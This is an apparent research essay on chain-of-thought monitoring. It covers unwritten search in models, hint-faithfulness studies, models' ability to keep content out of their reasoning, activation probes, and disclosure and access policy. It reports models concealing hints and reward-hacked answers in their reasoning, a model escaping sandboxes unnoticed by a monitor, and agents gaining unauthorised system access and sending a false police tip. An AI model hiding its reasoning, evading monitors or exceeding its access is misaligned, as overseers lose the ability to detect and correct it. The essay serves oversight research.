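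## Do trained models search without writing it down?

Some small research models search without writing it down. In about a third of test cases, one model's internal activations settled on one answer and then switched to another before it wrote anything. Nobody has shown this directly in a commercial model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier models could. It still does badly on Sudoku and similar puzzles when it can't write out its reasoning, so it probably needs the text for long stretches of trial and error. Publishing a model's full chain of thought can reveal only the part of the search that the model wrote down.

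### Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Even an unedited chain of thought can leave out whatever decided the answer. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. After confirming that a model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

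Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a message containing the answer and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

Anthropic expected models to mention hints more often if training made them rely more on their written reasoning. It rewarded an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

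In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings, less than 2% of its chains of thought disclosed this. In one published example, the reasoning favours the correct answer and then abruptly switches to the rewarded one without explaining why.

Other studies have found higher rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven types of cue and found that reasoning models were much more reliable than ordinary models at describing the cues that influenced them. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because 39% can be low for monitoring and still be an improvement on ordinary models. *Lie to Me* later found three models that acknowledged hints in at least 93% of their chains of thought, so the rate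 depends heavily on the model and the test.

Hint tests are weak evidence about search because a model can adopt a suggested answer without trying any alternatives. Anthropic also acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder problems, a model might have to write down what it was doing.

Hint tests also measure what influenced a model's answer, while backtracking is part of the steps the model took to reach it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the two as influence and process. A model could record or leave out its failed attempts whether or not it mentions the hint.

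Existing process tests don't measure backtracking either. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses one in which a monitor reads a chain of thought and identifies which theorems the model applied. A model could pass by writing down the theorems that worked, even if it had silently tried and rejected several others.

### A model that changes its answer before it writes

The clearest evidence of unwritten backtracking comes from *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. The researchers studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights. An ordinary transformer passes the text through each of its layers once before writing the next token. Huginn passes it through the same four layers many times, so it can do more work without writing more text:

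h₀ = P(x), hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁), pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ)).

Here x is the question, P is the first part of the network, and R is the block of four layers that repeats. hᵢ is the internal state after repetition i. C is the last part of the network, which turns that state into a score for every possible next token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The output layers of an ordinary network learn to make predictions only from its final state. Huginn's training used a random number of repetitions, so its output layers, C, learned to make predictions from the state after any repetition. Each pᵢ is therefore the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped at step i.

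The researchers ran the model for 30 steps on each of 260 multiple-choice questions, with the four options in 25 random orders, and tracked the probability of each option. When asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

The 32% of cases that met the paper's test for backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. This doesn't show how much backtracking helped, because one group may have contained easier cases. The 34% seems to be a relative difference. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of its backtracks, so a relative difference would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, worse than guessing among four options.

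A fairer comparison looks at the same cases before and after the switch. According to the paper, when the model switched answers, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, the next closest 22% and the least similar 6%. These wrong options add up to 100%, so if the figures cover every backtrack, the model never abandoned a correct answer, and backtracking raised its overall accuracy by about 17 percentage points (52% of 32%). If the researchers left out cases where the model abandoned a correct answer, the gain was smaller.

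The internal steps responded to the question in two ways that a fixed warm-up routine wouldn't explain. The model's probabilities took 54% more steps to stabilise when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When the researchers removed the correct option, the model remained uncertain through all 30 steps.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The question supplies all four answers, so the model only has to compare them, and later steps may just correct a first impression. The results don't show the model building a partial solution and returning to an earlier state, as a search program does. In the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 9, evidence of this would show the model calculating 5 − 2 internally, dropping it, and starting again with 9 − 5.

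Some models combine repeated layers with a written chain of thought. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two such models, from the Ouro family, on eight tasks with different numbers of repetitions. Between four and eight repetitions, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with the length of the reasoning or with changes in the models' success rates. Extra internal computation may therefore affect how much the text reveals even when its length stays about the same.

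### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter than its predecessor's and less useful to monitors. According to OpenAI's safety report, the model seems to have less tendency to write its reasoning down and less need to. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A developer might be able to correct the reduced tendency by training the model to write more, but if the model doesn't need the text, the extra writing might not reflect how it reached the answer.

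The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models that AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and Astra itself may have answered in seconds.

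*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers told Astra to begin its reply with the final answer and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes by their estimate, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

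The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, which left too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced one version of the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. When a commenter questioned the assumption, the researchers replied that Astra did badly even on some short puzzles.

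For backtracking, those puzzles are the most informative part of the study. The table shows how often each model was right without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37% | 70% |
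| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number-grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. Each lookup depends on the one before, but there is only one path, so the model never has to undo a step. In Sudoku and KenKen, a solver may have to try a digit, find a contradiction and take it back, and Astra did much worse on both. Its time horizon was about 90 seconds for Sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen, compared with 24 minutes for competition mathematics. Sudoku was also the game in which Qin and colleagues found that a small model did better with one long written search than with many short attempts.

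This suggests that Astra still needs to write in order to do much backtracking. But Astra also improved greatly on chess and the Tower of London, which require looking ahead too. It might have searched internally on these puzzles, or recognised familiar positions. The scores don't show which, because they measure only whether the answer was right.

Meaningless extra tokens also helped Astra. Its score rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem. The numbers contain no information about the solution, but the network does some computation at each one. The irrelevant search traces in the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues may have helped partly for the same reason. The researchers who tested Astra report no filler test for Sudoku or KenKen, so it isn't clear whether filler would help with puzzles that may require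 backtracking.

### Reports about Astra's design

Press reports have linked these abilities to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly, as Huginn does, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The measurements of what Astra can do without writing are valid whatever its design. Even if the reports are correct, Huginn's 32% wouldn't indicate how often Astra backtracks internally, because Huginn is a small model that answered multiple-choice questions.

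*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate among safety researchers when Astra came out. Some argued that it did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

### Why unwritten reasoning may increase

Models may come to write less of their reasoning even if nobody trains them to hide it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, reason better without a chain of thought. Developers always try to lower perplexity during the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought.

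The study also measured how well models can control what their reasoning contains, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned about the problem in May.

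These findings concern reasoning in general, and neither OpenAI nor AISI reports how often a model tries something internally and abandons it. A more capable model might write down fewer failed attempts because its unwritten reasoning finds the right approach immediately, in which case the shorter trace would be accurate. It might also try a wrong approach and drop it before writing anything. The same uncertainty applies to the think-backtrack model, which solved more problems after training on traces without the last step of each search.

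### Can models leave things out on request?

A model that needs to write down its search might still be able to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were very bad at this. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Some kept failing even after writing in their reasoning that they were not complying.

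Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control slightly. In one open-weight model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI later found that reinforcement learning can increase control, which suggests that the effect depends on what the training rewards.

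Six months later, the reassuring result no longer held for OpenAI's newest model, Astra. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control, so Astra's shorter reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

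In one example, the model has to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" but is instructed to think about anything else. Astra writes about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window in its reasoning, then answers correctly. The two older models name a likely candidate in their reasoning despite the instruction. But the question mainly requires recalling a name, so the example shows only that Astra can recall a fact without writing about it.

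A harder problem would test whether a model can conceal a search that it needs to write down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. Length also seems to be a limit. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when asked, but struggle to keep this up when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

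That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to see failed attempts, because the longest searches tend to contain the most of them. However, none of these studies reports asking a model specifically to leave out its failed attempts. Leaving them out might be easier than writing in alternating capital letters, since a model could learn the style from the many finished solutions in its training text. It could also be harder if the model needs to reread a failed attempt to avoid repeating it.

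These studies measure what models can do when someone instructs them. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. More control also doesn't always mean less monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test.

### Can reading activations replace reading text?

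If part of a search stays in a model's activations, an overseer could try to find it there. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the numbers game ChainSearch, tests what probes can detect during a search. The model has only three million weights, so the researchers could examine every part of it at many points in each trace.

The researchers knew, for every position in a trace, whether the model could still reach the target without going back. In the earlier example, the target is 425 and the search abandons its first step, 6 × 75 = 450, although a solution from there still exists, so the label for that position would be "reachable". An overseer who could read this from the activations might learn whether a model had a good reason to go back, which the word BACK alone doesn't show.

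Probes detected information in the activations about whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be correct. They could predict correctness better than chance from early in the trace. Their accuracy was highest at the end, but by then anyone could check the written expression, so the early predictions are more useful for oversight. The pattern was almost the same when the analysis included only traces with eight returns or fewer.

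Pushing the activations did not consistently improve the model's reasoning, even in directions the researchers had chosen to make a correct final answer more likely. Backtracking may be easier to influence. Cheng and colleagues made models more or less likely to write words such as "wait" by changing activations linked to confidence. Nwadike and colleagues cite other experiments that changed how often models backtracked or expressed uncertainty. These results show that activations contain signals related to backtracking, but they don't list the attempts a model made.

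Another advantage of text is that a reader can notice something unexpected. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires labelled examples. A program can calculate the correct label for every position in ChainSearch, but no program can do this for a legal argument or a week of work on a large piece of software. The ChainSearch model had also learned to write down every return, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe could find one that a model had left out.

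Huginn's internal steps are easier to read, and *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* argues that this makes models of its type unusually transparent. But the method for reading these steps depends on training the output layers to read unfinished states. It shows the model's prediction for the next token, which is enough to follow a choice between four options. In a long task, though, the next token might be "the", and its probability would reveal little about which plan the model was considering. The researchers haven't tested the method on larger models or open-ended tasks.

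For now, monitoring a model's activations can supplement reading its text but not replace it. OpenAI names activation monitoring, perhaps combined with other methods, as one possible way to make up for less informative reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that until some method offers as much insight as the text does, a move to latent reasoning would undermine every other condition for monitoring a chain of thought.

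Overseers can also rely on a model's actions, but these are becoming less reliable evidence too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex operations, perhaps because they involved more actions it could notice.

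## Who should be able to read which part of the reasoning?

A company's own monitors and qualified outside evaluators should be able to read the raw chain of thought, while users should get summaries that mention the attempts a model abandoned. The evaluators could then check the company's claims without competitors seeing the full text. But nobody has tested whether users would benefit from such summaries, and a rule requiring them would work only if someone outside the company could compare them with the raw text.

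### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four arrangements. Most entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Raw text for everyone | Summaries for users, raw text for the maker's monitors | Summaries for users, raw text for monitors and qualified outsiders | Summaries that must report abandoned attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User understanding | Most detail, but hard to follow | Easy to read, but failed attempts may vanish | No change for users | Easy to read, with the main failures included |
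| Detection of misbehaviour | Many readers, few of them trained | Depends on the maker alone | Outsiders can find what the maker missed | Users might notice more |
| Outside verification | Anyone can check | Almost none | Selected evaluators can check | Possible only with access to the raw text |
| Distillation risk | Highest | Lowest | Slightly higher, through leaks | Slightly higher, because summaries contain more |
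| Pressure on the reasoning | Highest | Lowest from readers, though training can still distort it | Low, if findings don't feed into training | Some, because fewer failures would look better |

Publishing the raw reasoning text would help outside researchers most. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play a board game against one another but could study the reasoning of only 14, because the other 13 returned summaries that left out intermediate steps. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept closed models in their study of Go problems. These models' summaries still showed them switching between possible moves, but the length of the summaries didn't indicate how much each model had searched.

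However, if customers can read the raw reasoning, the company has more reason to train the model to make it presentable, which can teach the model to hide its intentions. Public reasoning is also the easiest to copy.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly show users summaries of the reasoning and keep the raw text private. Outsiders then have to trust the companies that their monitors work well and their summaries are accurate. Giving evaluators the raw text would largely solve this problem without increasing the pressure from customers.

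A company could require its summaries to report abandoned attempts whether or not it lets evaluators read the raw text, but someone has to check that the summaries comply. Asimov's Addendum pointed out in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) that third parties had few tools for judging how faithful a summary is to the full reasoning. An evaluator with the raw text could sample conversations, list the abandoned attempts and count how many the summaries mention. Without such checks, a company could report a few harmless attempts and omit one in which the model planned to cheat.

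The same post proposes giving full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications. These businesses have a stronger claim to it than ordinary users, but a competitor could be one of these customers, so the company would need to vet them all much as it vets evaluators.

### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman make the most detailed proposal for what companies should disclose. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and recommend a disclosure for each. If an early condition fails, the later ones matter little.

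| Condition | How it can fail | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in its activations instead | The raw text and relevant details of the model's architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The language drifts into compressed shorthand | An average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
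| It reflects the model's computation | The text justifies an answer the model had already reached, or contains a hidden code | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or misleading reasoning persuades it | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| The text helps more than actions alone | The text is too poor to help, or monitoring of actions catches up | Monitors' results with actions only, reasoning only and both |

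Access to the raw text also makes the other disclosures easier to verify, since an outsider can't reproduce a legibility or faithfulness score without it. Davies and Bearman would limit this access to qualified outsiders because of the risks of copying and harmful content.

They ask for several faithfulness tests because each detects a different failure. Besides adding hints and altering the reasoning, they suggest rewording it while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording probably contained information that an ordinary reader couldn't see.

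None of the five disclosures measures whether failed attempts remain in the text. The displayed reasoning could be clear and show both the model's use of hints and its harmful plans, but still leave out most of its backtracking.

### How the proposal compares with current practice

Davies and Bearman chose these disclosures from 21 candidates, which they drew from research papers, company reports and their own framework. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five questions:

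- How much would it reveal about monitorability?
- Does a tested method of measuring it exist?
- Could an outsider verify the result?
- How easily could a developer collect it?
- Would companies realistically agree to disclose it?

They then compared candidates within each condition, so some rejected candidates scored higher than some chosen ones. They broke ties by choosing the more direct measure. For example, legibility tied with a measure of how much of the reasoning the text covers, at 18 points out of 25. A measure of how much the text improves monitoring tied with the amount of computation per reasoning token, at 16.

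The scores are rough. The paper defines only the lowest and highest values on its scale, and one researcher assigned the scores and a second reviewed them. About ten other researchers commented on the leading candidates, but nobody scored the list independently. A different panel might well have broken the ties differently.

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They gave all three full marks for reporting how much the reasoning improves monitoring, but partial marks on the other four items.

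The paper calls the full set feasible because each item has been reported by at least one company. The argument works well for legibility, which Google measures in the way the paper proposes, but less well for faithfulness, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, because they had to rely largely on the companies' own evaluations. They also acknowledge that disclosure doesn't prevent a decline in monitorability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and released it anyway.

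### Letting outsiders read the raw text

The clearest precedent for outside access is METR's pilot risk assessment, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report*. It shows that companies can share the raw reasoning of even their internal models with outsiders without publishing it, but not that they would do so routinely or after an unfavourable report.

Other commitments leave more to the company's discretion. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind may share raw reasoning with an evaluator if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that leaks are a serious danger. If an evaluator needs permission for each request, the company could deny access when the evidence becomes embarrassing to it.

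An incident in 2026 shows why outside access to a model's reasoning may matter. A group of OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running at the time. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Outside investigators can check a company's account of what went wrong, provided the company has kept the reasoning text.

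Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on evaluators' private judgement. The science of how AI systems might escape human control is young, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor can simply confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't challenge the evaluator's reading of it or develop better standards.

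This is a good objection to treating an evaluator's approval as proof of safety, but it doesn't require publishing every chain of thought. Evaluators could publish their methods, error rates and enough excerpts for others to judge their conclusions. They could also publish counts, such as how many abandoned plans they found and how many of those the company's summaries mentioned. Some disagreements would still depend on text the public couldn't see.

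### Where other researchers stand

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Korbak and colleagues would also allow a small decline if training the reasoning directly made the model much safer.

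The proposal includes no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. More readers could find more problems, but companies might respond by training the text to "look safe" so that they avoid legal or reputational trouble. The proposal's weakness is that it sets no minimum test result for release. A company can run every test, publish a poor result and still decide that other benefits justify the release.

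The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, shares the concern about pressure. In a January 2026 brief, it advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" where appropriate, but makes no recommendation to publish them. It also prefers architectures that require written reasoning, at least until researchers have other methods that offer as much insight.

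Like OpenAI's argument for hiding o1's reasoning, this is mainly a reason not to optimise the text. A company could publish the text and commit not to optimise it, though outsiders would struggle to verify this. The Forum's members also benefit commercially from keeping their models' reasoning away from competitors. The Forum's argument may still be right, but it supports hiding the text from the public only, and the brief doesn't recommend giving outside evaluators access.

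Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would go further. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, their September 2026 essay, *The case for reasoning transparency*, calls for company commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and for more scrutiny of training methods. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which states that its essays are not Google's official view.

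This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the best access to the evidence, but there is no standard test for meeting it. A strict regulator might therefore block a useful design because nobody could prove it harmless, while a lenient one might accept whichever test the company happened to pass. Korbak and colleagues add that a firm commitment to preserve current reasoning could rule out safer ways of training it.

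A proposal from Redwood Research would have developers report a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. A larger number would mean that the model could do more reasoning without writing it down, but it wouldn't show whether the model used that ability to search.

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from a legal perspective that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents including the Hugging Face one and another in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. After such an incident, the model's reasoning might help investigators tell a mistake from a deliberate plan.

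A critic could reply that courts can hold a company responsible for what its agents do without knowing why they did it. Reasoning can also be unfaithful, so it might mislead a court about the model's aims. And if lawyers can use the reasoning against a company, the company has a motive to delete it or to train the model to write reasoning that sounds innocent. A legal duty to hand over the reasoning would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep it and limits on training the model to change what it writes there.

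### What the law requires

Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI and, according to the institute, advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that could pose systemic risks. The code is optional because companies may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information and access to models.

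The code's clearest provision on who can read a model's reasoning concerns outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give them adequate access, such as access to chains of thought and activations. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

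This comes close to the arrangement in which qualified outsiders read the raw text, but it has exceptions. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Access to chains of thought is also only one example of what counts as adequate, so a company might argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need it.

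Signatories must also reduce systemic risks to an acceptable level and send the AI Office a report on each model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" as a possible safety measure, along with others such as filtering training data. According to Constantin, the code turns reports on monitorability into filings with the AI Office. This is most clearly true if a company relies on readable reasoning as a safety measure.

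None of these provisions gives users a right to see the reasoning or requires a summary to mention failed attempts.

Some US states require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation must follow. A company could report an incident on time and have no chain of thought left to examine.

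### Marking where each return leads

Even someone allowed to read the raw text may struggle to follow a search. When a model writes "let me try a different approach", it often doesn't identify the earlier point it is returning to. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, trained models to record that point. Each position in the search gets a number, and each new step begins with what they call a parent pointer, the number of the position it starts from.

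One of their examples is a maze on a grid. The model starts at row 7, column 6, moves up twice to row 5, and finds a wall on its left. The next line of the ordinary trace is a move left to row 6, column 5, so a reader has to work out that the model first went back one square. With a parent pointer, the line also gives the square the model went back to.

The researchers tested this on mazes, block-stacking problems and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights on search traces with or without pointers, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only when both the trace was valid and the answer was correct, and subtracted up to half a point for long searches.

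| Task | Solved without pointers | Solved with pointers | Average search steps without pointers | Average search steps with pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 97.3% | 100.0% | 8.25 | 7.31 |
| Mazes | 94.9% | 100.0% | 14.80 | 14.28 |
| Sokoban | 85.9% | 89.6% | 63.54 | 52.82 |

Pointers helped the Sokoban model use its own record of the search. The published figures imply that the model found a solution during its search but then wrote the wrong final plan on about 10% of all puzzles without pointers and 5% with them. The search itself failed no less often with pointers, so nearly all of the gain in Sokoban seems to have come from reading the trace correctly. Pointers might also help people read the trace, although Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

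Pointers also make individual steps easier to check, because a program given a step's starting point can test whether the move is allowed. When the researchers used such a program to block illegal moves in Sokoban, which they couldn't do with the ordinary traces, the success rate rose to 98.9%.

The maze experiments also give a reason to keep some failures in the training text. When Kang and colleagues left out attempted moves into walls, neither type of model learned to search properly. They suggest that the remaining moves no longer followed an order the model could learn.

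### Showing an outline of the search

A company could use this structure to show a search without showing all of its text. The table gives an example for the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 9.

| Full trace with pointers | Outline for the user |
|---|---|
| From 0: 5 − 2 = 3, giving position 1. | Attempt 1, from the start: two steps. Dropped because it left out the 9. |
| From 1: 8 × 3 = 24, giving position 2. The 9 is unused. | |
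| From 0: 9 − 5 = 4, giving position 3. | Attempt 2, from the start: three steps. Reached 24 with all four numbers. |
| From 3: 8 − 2 = 6, giving position 4. | |
| From 4: 4 × 6 = 24, giving position 5. | |

The pointers alone would show that the model abandoned one branch and returned to the start, but the user also needs to know why. *TreeSeeker* (2026), a system for long research tasks, keeps this kind of record for its own use, compressing abandoned branches into short "failure cues" and keeping only the latest steps in full. A summary for users could do the same, and an evaluator could ask to open any branch and compare it with its description.

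A company could extract an outline from its model's finished reasoning instead of training the model to write pointers. Chen, Li and colleagues used a language model to turn ordinary reasoning into a tree of the moves discussed in it. Bai and colleagues did the same for Go, and their best extractor agreed with human experts 93% to 98% of the time. Extracting the outline afterwards puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, whereas training a model to follow a prescribed format might make its text less faithful. But the extractor can make mistakes, and it needs the raw text.

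An accurate outline of a model's reasoning can still mislead. In the study by Chen, Li and colleagues, the longest line of play that a model considered on a turn averaged less than two moves. Some lines went deeper, but a formula that ignored everything after the first move predicted the models' choices better than one that used the whole tree. When only one formula was right, it was the simpler one 1,236 times and the other 512 times. A user who saw the deeper branches in an outline might wrongly assume that they had decided the move.

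The method also suits games better than open-ended work. A board position is easy to number, but a model writing a legal argument may return to half of an earlier idea and combine it with a new one. Kang and colleagues tested only one small model on three puzzles, and they say other tasks would need additional designs. An outline would still omit anything the model never wrote down.

Outlines may also carry some risk of copying. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper concluding that models learn to reason more from the structure of examples than from their content. An outline without the working would probably be much less useful to a competitor than the raw text, but nobody has measured the difference.
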